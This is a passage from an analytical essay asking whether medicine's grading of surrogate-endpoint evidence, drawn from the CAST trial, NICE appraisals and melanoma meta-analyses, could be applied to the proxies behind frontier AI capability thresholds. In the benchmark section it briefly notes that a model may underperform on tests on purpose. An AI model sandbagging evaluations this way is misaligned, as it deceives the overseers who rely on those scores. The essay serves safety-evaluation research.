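# Grading the evidence behind AI safety thresholds: can the ladder used for surrogate endpoints in medicine be transplanted?

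## What are surrogate endpoints and AI safety proxies, and why compare them?

A surrogate endpoint is something medical researchers measure in place of the result they care about, because the surrogate is quicker or cheaper to measure. That result, such as survival or quality of life, is called the final outcome. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Its *International collaboration provides new guidance on the use of surrogate endpoints* gives the example of a drug that lowers blood pressure, where lower blood pressure is the surrogate and fewer heart attacks and strokes are the final outcome.

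Companies that build the most capable AI models have a similar problem. Before releasing a model, they want to know whether it would help someone cause severe harm, for instance through a biological attack. They cannot observe the attack, so they use a safety proxy, which is a measurement that stands in for the risk, such as the model's score on a virology test. Medical researchers have worked for decades on when to trust a stand-in, and they learned partly from a disaster.

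### The CAST trial

Surrogate endpoints can make trials smaller and shorter. *Time to review the role of surrogate endpoints in health policy* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from heart disease. A trial that counts deaths and heart attacks may need thousands or tens of thousands of patients and several years, while one that measures the thickness of an artery wall may need a few hundred patients and a few weeks or months. Between 2005 and 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 206 new drug uses, 91 of them based only on trials with a surrogate as their main endpoint.

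In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with many ventricular premature beats (extra heartbeats out of rhythm) had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and the FDA approved both. Doctors reasoned that fewer extra beats must mean fewer deaths. They wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for drugs of this type, as Mike Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health recalls in the agency's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Many thought a placebo trial would be unethical because it seemed obvious that the drugs worked.

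The sceptics still got their trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). The investigators first gave each patient a drug and checked with a heart monitor whether the extra beats subsided. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 responded, and the investigators randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent fatal arrhythmias and cardiac arrests, but these occurred in 33 patients on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients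 on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

This result is hard to explain away because every patient in the comparison had already shown the desired change in the surrogate while taking a drug. The extra beats did predict death and the drugs did suppress them, but nobody had checked whether suppressing them with these drugs would save lives. Even in the final analysis, the investigators could not say how the drugs had killed people. The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets later summarized the lesson as "a correlate does not a surrogate make", a line quoted by Ciani and colleagues.

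The missing check is validation, which Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, describe as evidence that a treatment's effect on the surrogate will reliably predict a meaningful effect on the final outcome. Some surrogates predict outcomes well. Lauer points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes and heart attacks. But the evidence applies only to a particular use, because a surrogate that works for one class of drug in one disease may fail for another.

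### What AI developers measure, and why

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats.

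That description is in words, so somebody has to connect it to the number a test produces. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes doing this by defining the capability level at which misuse could occur, then mapping it to a concrete score on a suite of tasks.

AI developers use proxies because they cannot stage the harm itself to measure it, and they have very little history to go on. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that asking people to develop a biological weapon, to see how far a model gets them, raises obvious ethical and security problems. In US aviation, the regulator can demand that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and engineers can work towards that figure using accident data and well-understood modes of failure. *Thresholds for Frontier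 AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, contrasts this with AI, where historical data are lacking and failures may take forms that nobody has seen. Developers also have to decide before release, when the public has not yet used the model.

The developers do not dispute that they are using proxies, and the Forum's brief calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk". How good the proxies are remains an open question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a condition taken directly from medicine, that a proxy supports claims about the final outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest.

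The comparison is awkward in one respect, because medical surrogates mostly stand in for a treatment's benefits, while AI developers use proxies for harm. Ciani and colleagues repeat a saying from the field, "there is no surrogate for safety", by which they mean that researchers usually have to watch patients for a long time to learn about a treatment's harms.

### From a test score to harm

In CAST a single inference failed, the one from heartbeat to death. The usual argument about AI misuse has four:

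benchmark score → model capability → uplift for a person → attempted attack → harm

Each arrow is a separate claim, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

**Score to capability.** A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a crossed evaluation of five safety benchmarks, found that scores depended on the test protocol and were not intrinsic properties of the model. Those benchmarks measure harmful output rather than dangerous skill, but skill tests raise the same concern because a model may do better with better tools or more computing time. A model may also underperform on purpose. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers turn an abstract idea into a set of prompts and then turn the answers into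 a number. In the review's example, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 68% test only single exchanges with a model, though most people don't use models that way.

**Capability to uplift.** A model may know how to culture a virus and still add little for somebody who has a textbook and a search engine. Uplift is the difference the model makes: how much better people perform a task with it than with the other resources available to them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring it as a ratio,

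U = (performance of people with the AI) ÷ (performance of people without it),

where the people without it can still search the web. A ratio of 1 means no uplift and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well. If people score zero unaided and something above zero with help, the ratio is infinite, and the authors treat that as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely reaches this question. The exercise typically ends when the harmful text appears, before anyone has tried to act on it. Even a proper uplift experiment has to use a harmless task in place of the dangerous one, so it brings in one more stand-in that needs checking.

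**Uplift to attempt, and attempt to harm.** A helpful model does no damage if nobody with bad intentions uses it, or if defenders stop them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split this part of the chain into four quantities. In the simplest form one multiplies them:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

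Suppose, hypothetically, that ten groups each attempt two cyberattacks a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The expected damage is then $10 million a year. A model that doubles the chance of success raises it to $20 million. If the model also attracts ten more groups, it rises to $40 million. Tests of hacking skill don't measure how many groups a model will attract.

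The values for these quantities come largely from expert judgement. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a small pilot on one step of one scenario, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company tries to build and deploy malware. They showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-contest problems, and asked for the group's chance of success with that model's help. Without a model, the starting figure was 25%. The experts' estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Only seven experts answered every question, the researchers set aside two people's answers because of a misunderstanding, and the experts disagreed widely.

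For the larger cyber study, Murray and colleagues asked nine experts about every quantity in one scenario. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Part of that gap is arithmetic, because probabilities, unlike counts, cannot exceed one. But it also fits the general picture that people know least about the later arrows. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, which means it was larger for the more capable models that worry people most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

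A developer relies on less of this chain when a model scores low than when it scores high. Google DeepMind's researchers write that they would typically use capability tests to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary abilities. If an attack does require those abilities, and the test does show that the model lacks them, the developer doesn't have to estimate how many attackers there are. Once a model does well on the test, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough or defend claims about the rest of the chain.

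### A good proxy can have a badly placed threshold

Whether a proxy tracks a risk is a factual question, and people often confuse it with the question of where to set the threshold. Even if a virology score tracked the risk of a biological attack perfectly, a developer would still have to choose the score at which to stop, because validation doesn't determine it. That choice depends partly on facts, since someone has to work out how much risk goes with each score, and partly on how much risk is acceptable.

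Medicine keeps the evidence that a surrogate predicts an outcome fairly separate from the judgement of what that outcome is worth. European regulators approved dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, on a surrogate. Within a year, 77% of patients taking it had a complete cytogenetic response (a laboratory sign that the leukaemia is retreating), compared with 66% on an older drug. For NICE's appraisal, analysts used historical survival data to convert these response rates into life expectancy, and estimated 22.7 years with dasatinib and 21.3 with the older drug, as Ciani and colleagues recount. NICE still had to decide how much the health service should pay for the extra 1.4 years, and it judged dasatinib poor value as a first treatment, at more than £200,000 for each year of life in full health.

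*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting from the acceptable risk. A developer or regulator would first set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and finally set the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. British nuclear regulation has limits of this kind. It treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Setting such a limit for AI means weighing harms against benefits, accounting for the cost of safeguards and deciding how to treat uncertainty. Trials cannot settle these choices, which the paper calls normative trade-offs.

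Developers have mostly skipped this step. Under the definition in OpenAI's framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Better evidence for OpenAI's tests would not supply that link.

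A developer that knows its proxy is weak can set the threshold low to leave a margin for error. A weak proxy with a low threshold might therefore stop a dangerous model that a strong proxy with a threshold set too high would let through.

### The proposal

For each proxy used in a threshold decision, developers would publish a grade for the best evidence that the proxy predicts harm. The grades would be randomised trials, observational studies, expert opinion and no evidence. Outsiders could then tell whether a threshold rests on experiments or on somebody's judgement.

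These four grades are adapted from the categories Wheaton and Bujkiewicz used to sort the surrogates they found in NICE's cancer appraisals by the support offered for each. NICE's own manual has three levels and divides the evidence differently.

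## What does NICE's ranking say, and where do the four categories come from?

When a company asks NICE to recommend a new treatment, it usually submits an economic model that estimates length and quality of life from trial results. If the trial measured only a surrogate, the model needs a link from the surrogate to those outcomes. NICE's appraisal manual (2022, last updated in March 2026) covers that link in seven short paragraphs. NICE prefers final outcomes, but a company that cannot use them has to supply evidence for the link and explain how its model quantifies it.

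### The three levels

NICE recognises three levels of evidence and numbers them so that 1 is the best:

- **Level 3, biological plausibility.** There is a credible biological reason for the surrogate and the final outcome to be related.
- **Level 2, consistent association.** The surrogate and the final outcome go together, usually in observational studies, where researchers record what happens to people without assigning treatments.
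- **Level 1, matching treatment effects.** Randomised trials show that the technology's effect on the surrogate comes with a commensurate effect on the final outcome.

Ciani and colleagues, whose 2017 paper NICE cites for these levels, illustrate them with blood pressure. If groups of people with higher average blood pressure have worse cardiovascular outcomes, that is level 2 evidence. Level 1 evidence would be trials in which treatments that lowered blood pressure also brought a matching fall in strokes.

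Taken literally, level 1 is puzzling, because if trials had already shown how a new drug affects survival, nobody would need the surrogate. Ciani and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and resolve it by using evidence from older trials, ideally of drugs in the same class.

For validation, NICE prefers a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling) of randomised trials to a single such trial. The pooled trials should have measured the effects on both the surrogate and the final outcome, and NICE recommends methods that estimate the two effects jointly. Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues explain why in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (2026), guidance from a task force of the health economics society ISPOR. A simpler regression treats each trial's effect on the surrogate as if it were known exactly, which can make the link between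 the surrogate and the final outcome look more certain than it is.

NICE asks for biological plausibility for every surrogate, so the levels are less like a ladder than they look. Even a company with a meta-analysis of twenty trials has to explain the mechanism. Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe plausibility as necessary but not sufficient.

Validation holds only for a particular population and type of technology, so a company that wants to apply a validated relationship to different patients, or to a drug that works differently, has to justify this thoroughly. For this, NICE recommends statistical methods that use information from similar classes of drug.

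NICE's committees decide case by case what level of evidence is acceptable, without a fixed threshold. They may accept weaker evidence for rare conditions and for some devices and diagnostic tests. Whatever the level, the company has to quantify the uncertainty in the link between the surrogate and the final outcome and include it in its cost-effectiveness results.

### Good evidence for a poor surrogate

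A level describes the kind of study behind a surrogate. It leaves open how well the surrogate did in that study, which is why Ciani and colleagues make the levels only the first of three steps:

1. Establish the level of evidence.
2. Measure the strength of the association between the surrogate and the final outcome.
3. Quantify the relationship, so that a drug's effect on the surrogate yields a predicted effect on the final outcome.

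Cancer trials show why the first step is not enough. Many of them measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. Ciani and colleagues report that there is level 1 evidence, the best kind on NICE's scale, linking it to overall survival in the four most-studied advanced solid tumours (bowel, lung, breast and ovarian cancer). But with few exceptions the correlations were below 0.7, so much of this evidence shows that progression-free survival is a mediocre predictor of how long people live.

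The third step produces figures like dasatinib's extra 1.4 years of life, which NICE needs because it pays for an amount of benefit.

### Comparing patients and comparing trials

With data on individual patients from many trials, researchers can calculate two different associations between a surrogate and a final outcome.

**Individual-level association** compares patients. Do the patients whose cancer returns early also die early? If so, the surrogate is useful for prognosis.

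**Trial-level association** compares treatments. Each trial is one point on a graph that plots the drug's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the final outcome. If the points lie close to a sloping line, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the final outcome. A decision about a new drug depends on this relationship, called trial-level surrogacy.

The first can be strong while the second is weak, as with the extra heartbeats in CAST. A drug can also do harm by a route that doesn't involve the surrogate. Regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone because it lowered glycated haemoglobin, a marker of blood sugar levels over recent months, but later meta-analyses linked the drug to more heart attacks.

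The usual measure of trial-level association is R squared (R²), also called the coefficient of determination. It is the share of the variation in the drugs' effects on the final outcome explained by their effects on the surrogate. It ranges from 0, where the surrogate explains none of the variation, to 1, where it explains all of it. The correlation, R, is the square root of R², so an R² of 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8.

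Suciu, Eggermont and colleagues, in *Relapse-Free Survival as a Surrogate for Overall Survival* (2018), calculated both associations for melanoma, a skin cancer. They pooled data on 6,815 patients from 13 randomised trials of interferon, given after surgery to stop the cancer returning. The surrogate was relapse-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Across patients, its correlation with overall survival was 0.90, which is unsurprising because half of those who relapsed died within about eleven months. Across trials, R² was only 0.24, and the researchers called this estimate unreliable because its confidence interval was so wide, from below zero to 0.65.

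One trial of 107 patients was responsible. A hazard ratio compares how fast events happen in two groups, and 1 means no difference. In this trial the hazard ratio was 0.72 for relapse or death, meaning that these events happened at 72% of the rate in the comparison group, but it was 1.11 for death alone. Interferon therefore seemed to delay relapses without saving lives. Suciu and colleagues left the trial out because it had enrolled some patients with more advanced disease, and R² rose to 0.91. Still, with only 13 points on the graph, whether the surrogate looked excellent or close to useless depended on including one small trial.

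### From a hazard ratio of 0.57 to a prediction about survival

NICE used this melanoma research in its appraisal TA553, whose papers list the interferon meta-analysis among their sources. The appraisal assessed pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy, for patients who had had stage 3 melanoma completely removed by surgery. In a trial of 1,019 patients, the hazard ratio for recurrence-free survival (the same surrogate under another name) was 0.57 compared with placebo. After a median of 16 months, too few patients had died to measure the effect on overall survival.

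Suciu and colleagues had fitted a line to their 12 remaining trials:

HR for death = exp(0.0106 + 0.9874 × ln(HR for relapse or death))

Here HR is the hazard ratio, ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. An input of 0.57 gives about 0.58, so patients on pembrolizumab would be expected to die at about 58% of the rate of patients on placebo.

A line through 12 points is uncertain, so the researchers drew a 95% prediction band around it. They used the band to find the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on the final outcome. On the graph, this is where the band's upper edge crosses a hazard ratio of 1 for death, which happened at a hazard ratio of 0.77 for relapse-free survival. A drug with exactly that effect has a predicted hazard ratio for death of about 0.78, but the band just reaches 1, so the drug might not lengthen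 life at all. Lower hazard ratios mean larger effects, and below 0.77 the whole band falls under 1, which predicts longer survival.

Pembrolizumab's 0.57 is well below the threshold, and so is its entire confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.74. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz cite TA553 as one of only two appraisals in their review that quantified the relationship between a surrogate and a final outcome.

A surrogate threshold effect reflects both the strength of the relationship between the surrogate and the final outcome and the amount of data behind it. Weak relationships and small datasets widen the prediction band, so a drug needs a larger effect on the surrogate to meet the threshold. Ciani and colleagues note that in advanced stomach cancer, only very large effects on progression-free survival are likely to predict a significant effect on overall survival. In one lung cancer appraisal, the company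 cited a threshold of 0.88 for disease-free survival, which is much easier to meet.

The first of two reasons to be careful with the melanoma prediction is the size of the effect. None of the 12 trials used to fit the line had a hazard ratio for relapse below 0.72, so pembrolizumab's 0.57 lies well outside the range of the data. Suciu and colleagues also checked the formula against 13 further trials, two of which had effects on relapse about as large as pembrolizumab's, with hazard ratios of 0.59 and 0.62. For death, the formula would predict hazard ratios of about 0.60 and 0.63, but the observed ones were 0.72 and 0.83. Both trials were small, but their results suggest that the benefit could be real and a good deal smaller than the formula implies.

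The other is that pembrolizumab belongs to a newer class of drugs than interferon, the checkpoint inhibitors, which release a brake on the immune system. Suciu and colleagues could test their formula on one drug from that class, ipilimumab, and the formula did well, predicting a hazard ratio for death of 0.76 when the trial found 0.72. Ipilimumab's manufacturer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, had funded the analysis. Suciu and colleagues also warned that the relationship might weaken as treatment after relapse improved. Median survival with metastatic melanoma had already risen from nine months to between 25 and 30 months within five years, and the longer people live after a relapse, the less accurately a relapse predicts when they will die. Bujkiewicz and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an appraisal of nivolumab, which works in the same way as pembrolizumab, because that appraisal also relied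 on the interferon trials.

When NICE appraised pembrolizumab for stage 2 melanoma, an earlier form of the disease, it too treated the question as open and asked its committee again whether recurrence-free survival was a valid surrogate.

### Should there be a cut-off?

NICE sets no minimum for the strength of an association. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) asks for a correlation whose lower confidence limit is above 0.85, and Bujkiewicz and colleagues say it is the only agency of its kind with a numerical minimum.

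This test is hard to pass. In an appraisal of nivolumab for lung cancer, the correlation between the effects on event-free survival and overall survival was 0.864, with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.99. The estimate is above the German cut-off but the lower limit is below it, so the surrogate would fail, although NICE recommended the drug. The melanoma surrogate would pass only if the trial of 107 patients were excluded. Without that trial, the lower limit for R² was 0.81, or roughly 0.9 as a correlation, and with it the lower limit was below zero.

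NICE's technical guidance says that cut-offs may be unnecessary and that analysts should concentrate on the prediction and its uncertainty. This is reasonable because a correlation summarises past trials and is the same for every new drug, while a prediction also uses the new drug's own effect. A drug with a very large effect on a middling surrogate may be more likely to improve the final outcome than one that barely affects an excellent surrogate. But without a cut-off, a company cannot know in advance how good its evidence has to be, and two committees could reach different verdicts on similar evidence.

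### How three levels became four categories

Wheaton and Bujkiewicz began with the three levels. They took Ciani and colleagues' steps as their framework, read the documents from NICE's cancer appraisals, and recorded what support the companies had offered for each surrogate. What they found did not fit neatly, because some companies had relied on clinical opinion and several had offered nothing. The results therefore fall into four groups:

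| NICE's levels | Wheaton and Bujkiewicz's categories |
|---|---|
| Level 1: matching treatment effects in randomised trials | Evidence from randomised trials |
| Level 2: consistent association | Evidence from observational studies |
| Level 3: biological plausibility | Clinical opinion |
| No equivalent | No evidence |

These categories describe what companies sent in. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz don't propose them as a new scale or explain why they differ from the levels.

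Even the top category does not exactly match NICE's level 1. Level 1 requires randomised trials to have shown that a treatment's effect on the surrogate matches its effect on the final outcome, while the category requires only that the evidence come from randomised trials. In an appraisal of nivolumab for urinary tract cancer, for example, the company cited trial reports that contained no measure of association between the surrogate and survival, but Wheaton and Bujkiewicz still put the surrogate in the top category.

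The third row matters more for anyone who wants to borrow the scheme. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz describe 12 surrogates as resting on clinical opinion in their results, but as supported by "biological plausibility" in their discussion, which is a different kind of support.

A mechanism is a claim about how one thing leads to another, and other people can test it. For the melanoma drugs, the claim is roughly that surgery leaves some cancer cells behind, those cells grow into tumours elsewhere in the body, and those tumours kill, so a drug that destroys the cells early should save lives. Researchers can investigate each step, and Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend drawing the steps as a diagram, including any other routes by which the drug might affect the outcome. They add that if robust data show no relationship between the surrogate and the outcome, the biological rationale is no longer valid.

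A clinician's opinion that a surrogate is reliable may rest on a mechanism like this one, on memories of past patients, or on very little, and a reader can't tell which unless the clinician explains. A mechanism isn't always a safer guide, since before CAST a plausible mechanism and a near-consensus both misled cardiologists. But a reader who has the mechanism at least knows what to check. The grades proposed for AI safety proxies include expert opinion but have no place for a mechanism, so they also don't show whether an opinion rests on one.

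The same confusion appears elsewhere. Bujkiewicz and colleagues themselves list "expert knowledge" next to studies of disease processes as a source of level 3 evidence. NICE's committee also mixed the two when it reviewed pembrolizumab again, as NICE's *Pembrolizumab for adjuvant treatment of completely resected stage 3 melanoma* (2021) records. The trial had by then followed patients for a median of almost four years, but too few had died to estimate survival. Clinical experts told the committee that if a drug meaningfully extended the time patients lived without the cancer spreading to distant parts of the body, it would probably improve overall survival too. The committee agreed that this was "biologically plausible", concluded that pembrolizumab probably lengthened life by an uncertain amount, and recommended the drug.

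Wheaton and Bujkiewicz put the surrogate from this appraisal in their top category because the company had cited the meta-analysis of interferon trials. But the committee cited the experts when it explained why it accepted the surrogate. The surrogate could get the highest grade if judged by the evidence the company submitted, and a much lower one if judged by the reasons the committee gave.

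## Has grading surrogates improved decisions in medicine?

No published study seems to have tested this directly. A proper test would compare decisions made with and without surrogate grades, then follow the patients to see which decisions turned out better. Researchers have instead counted the evidence in agencies' published documents and checked whether it correlated with the final decision. They found a lot of weak support for surrogates, but little sign that the strength of the support affects which drugs get funded.

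### What 18 cancer appraisals contained

Wheaton and Bujkiewicz examined the cancer drug appraisals that NICE published between February 2022 and May 2023, a period that began just after NICE updated its guidance on surrogates. Of the 65 appraisals, 47 had documents to read, with 663 documents in total.

"Surrogate" or "surrogacy" appeared in 44 of the 47 appraisals, but often only because a standard form asks clinical experts whether any surrogates "adequately predict long-term clinical outcomes". Most of the returned forms left that question unanswered. The researchers excluded appraisals that did not really use a surrogate, which left 18. In 15 of those, the company explained that the trial did not yet have enough survival data.

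Some companies used several surrogates for one drug, so the 18 appraisals contained 37:

| Support the company offered | Surrogates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from randomised trials | 11 | 30% |
| Evidence from observational studies | 7 | 19% |
| Clinical opinion | 12 | 32% |
| No evidence | 7 | 19% |

For just over half of the surrogates, companies offered only a clinician's opinion or nothing. The later steps of validation were even less common. Companies reported a measure of association for only six surrogates, three of them in a single appraisal of nivolumab for lung cancer, and a predicted effect on the final outcome for only two.

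One of the two was the melanoma surrogate from TA553, and the other was progression-free survival in an appraisal of trastuzumab deruxtecan, a breast cancer drug. The company stated that every extra five months of median progression-free survival should bring about 8.7 extra months of median overall survival. The drug had added 17.9 months of progression-free survival, which by that rule would mean roughly 31 more months of life. But the company's economic model extrapolated the trial's incomplete survival curve instead of using the rule.

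This was typical, although one would expect a surrogate to matter most in the economic model. Going by Wheaton and Bujkiewicz's descriptions, 13 of the 18 models did not use the link between the surrogate and the final outcome. Most companies extrapolated from the few deaths in their own trials or took survival data from elsewhere. In an appraisal of pembrolizumab for Hodgkin lymphoma, the company assumed that the drug had no effect on survival. A different grade for the surrogate could not have changed the cost-effectiveness estimates in these 13 appraisals, although it might have changed how much the committee trusted them.

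When a model did depend on a surrogate, NICE's external reviewers examined the evidence more closely. For the leukaemia drug asciminib, the company used the time patients stayed on treatment to estimate survival. The reviewers found too little evidence for that link and preferred a model based on patients' blood and genetic responses, which had support in the literature. For the ovarian cancer drug niraparib, the company assumed a one-to-one relationship between progression-free and overall survival. The reviewers objected that the evidence for this was inconsistent, but NICE still recommended both drugs.

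### Did better evidence lead to more approvals?

NICE recommended 15 of the 18 drugs for routine use (83%). Across all 49 appraisals in which a company had made a submission, it recommended 40 (82%). Excluding the 18 gives a cleaner comparison, with 25 of the other 31 recommended (81%). Two more of the 18 drugs went to the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for promising drugs while more data are collected. The remaining drug is unaccounted for, and the table in the preprint by Wheaton and Bujkiewicz lists 16 recommendations rather than 15.

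Drugs appraised on surrogates therefore did about as well as other drugs. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz did not test whether drugs with well-supported surrogates did better than drugs with poorly supported ones, and their sample would have been too small for that comparison because almost every drug was accepted. The preprint lists all three appraisals containing an unsupported surrogate as recommended. Atezolizumab for lung cancer, one of the two drugs sent to the Cancer Drugs Fund, had a surrogate in the top category.

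Wheaton and Bujkiewicz searched for appraisals using the words "surrogate" and "surrogacy", so they may have missed some that used other terms. They also did not compare appraisals from before and after the manual's update, so their counts cannot show whether the new guidance helped.

*Validity of Surrogate Endpoints and Their Impact on Coverage Recommendations* (Ciani, Grigore and colleagues, 2021) is a broader study. It started with 23 drugs and devices that NICE had assessed using surrogates between 2013 and 2018, then added decisions on the same technologies by agencies in seven other countries, which gave 124 reports.

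Practice varied widely. About half of the reports (61) discussed the level of evidence for the surrogate, 27 gave a measure of association and 40 predicted an effect on the final outcome. NICE was the most thorough, discussing the level of evidence in 22 of its 23 reports. Agencies also disagreed about the same surrogates. Six assessed obeticholic acid, a liver drug, using two blood markers, which three agencies accepted and three rejected. Agreement among the eight agencies was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

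Reports that discussed the level of evidence had 4.6 times the odds of accepting the surrogate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 13.2), and it made no difference whether the evidence came from trials or anecdotes. This suggests that agencies reward companies for having evidence of any kind, which would be alarming, but some of the association may reflect how much each agency writes. Ciani and colleagues counted a surrogate as accepted only if the report clearly accepted it, and 52 of the 124 reports contained no clear verdict. An agency that writes detailed reports is more likely both to discuss the evidence and to state a verdict, and the analysis grouped reports by technology but not by agency.

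Canada's agency considered pooled patient data from breast cancer trials and declined to accept pathological complete response (no detectable cancer left after treatment) as a surrogate for long-term outcomes. NICE accepted progression-free survival for a lymphoma drug based on clinicians' opinions. Ciani and colleagues present the two cases as a sign that higher-level evidence does not always lead agencies to accept a surrogate. But the Canadian decision looks reasonable, because good trials can show that a surrogate is poor.

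The study's other main result was that accepting the surrogate had no clear association with approving the technology for funding. The odds ratio was 0.71, where 1 means no association, with a confidence interval of 0.23 to 2.20. That interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction, so the study does not show that validation is irrelevant. The researchers also grouped restricted approvals, which were 61 of the 113 published recommendations, with rejections. Their analysis would therefore have missed any case in which a well-supported surrogate turned a refusal into an approval at a discount.

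Some agencies clearly did consider the strength of the evidence. In 13 of the 20 rejections, the agency cited a lack of benefit, high uncertainty about outcomes or insufficient evidence for the link between the surrogate and the final outcome. But other considerations could outweigh these doubts. The only factor clearly associated with approval was whether the drug treated a rare disease, and that estimate was very imprecise. For example, Scotland's agency found "high uncertainty around the survival estimate" for the leukaemia drug bosutinib but approved it through a process for very rare conditions.

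Several agencies supported a surrogate by pointing out that American or European regulators had already accepted it, but this is weaker support than it sounds. Ciani and colleagues note that regulators ask a different question from these agencies, and that only about one in ten new drug uses that the FDA approved on the basis of a surrogate had a later trial that validated the surrogate or showed longer survival. A grade would help by making people trace the regulator's approval back to whatever evidence the regulator had.

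### What the agencies were missing

*Informed decision-making*, a 2022 review of validation methods, cites a survey by Grigore and colleagues in which 29 of 73 agencies (40%) had guidance that mentioned surrogates. Only a handful, including NICE and Germany's IQWiG, had detailed criteria for accepting one.

To improve on existing guidance, which its announcement called "fragmented", NICE led an international white paper with bodies from Canada, Australia and the United States, among others. The white paper sets out how companies should choose and check a surrogate and present the evidence to agencies. But clearer instructions solve only part of the problem. In focus groups reported in *Surrogate endpoints in cost-effectiveness analysis for use in health technology assessment* (2026), agency staff and others who work with them confirmed that guidance on validation was unclear. The discussions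 also revealed a tension between the demands of the statistical methods and the resources many agencies have.

The ISPOR task force also found a shortage of data. Few of the appraisals it looked at used level 1 evidence in an economic model. Bujkiewicz and colleagues explain that there are rarely enough mature trials to do this. They also found no consensus on which statistical methods or criteria to use. ISPOR's plain-language summary of their report is more critical, calling it surprising that so few companies validated surrogates rigorously when suitable methods were available. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can have a good method but no data to use it on, or have the data and still fail to validate the surrogate. A low grade does not show which of these happened.

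The task force argues that researchers should have access to individual patient data from all randomised trials, and that an independent organisation should run an open library of validation studies. With this library, companies would not each have to start their search from scratch, and agencies could see whether a surrogate had failed elsewhere.

### Study design is a crude measure of credibility

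Many other fields of medicine rank evidence by study design, and they have had problems with it. *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions* (2024) reports at least 80 published hierarchies. Most place expert opinion and laboratory research at the bottom, observational studies in the middle and randomised trials higher up.

The standing objection to grading studies by design is that you can learn little from a study's design about how well the researchers carried it out. *Levels of Evidence, Quality Assessment, and Risk of Bias* points out that a careful observational cohort study may be less biased than a badly run randomised trial. A randomised trial that relies on subjective ratings will also outrank a cohort study that counts deaths, even though the cohort study may have the more trustworthy outcome. People also sometimes mislabel a study's design, which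 makes its grade wrong.

Australia's experience is a warning to anyone who wants to apply an evidence hierarchy in a new field. Its National Health and Medical Research Council introduced a four-level hierarchy in 1999 to summarise evidence about treatments. *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment* reports that people applied it to questions that weren't about treatments. They also used the level as the whole appraisal, although the council had meant them to assess each study's quality separately. Readers are tempted to stop at a one-word grade because it is convenient.

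The best-known reply to these objections is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. GRADE keeps study design as the starting point: evidence from randomised trials starts high and observational evidence starts low. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find problems of five kinds, which *Integration of evidence-based research and practice in preventive and pediatric dentistry* lists:

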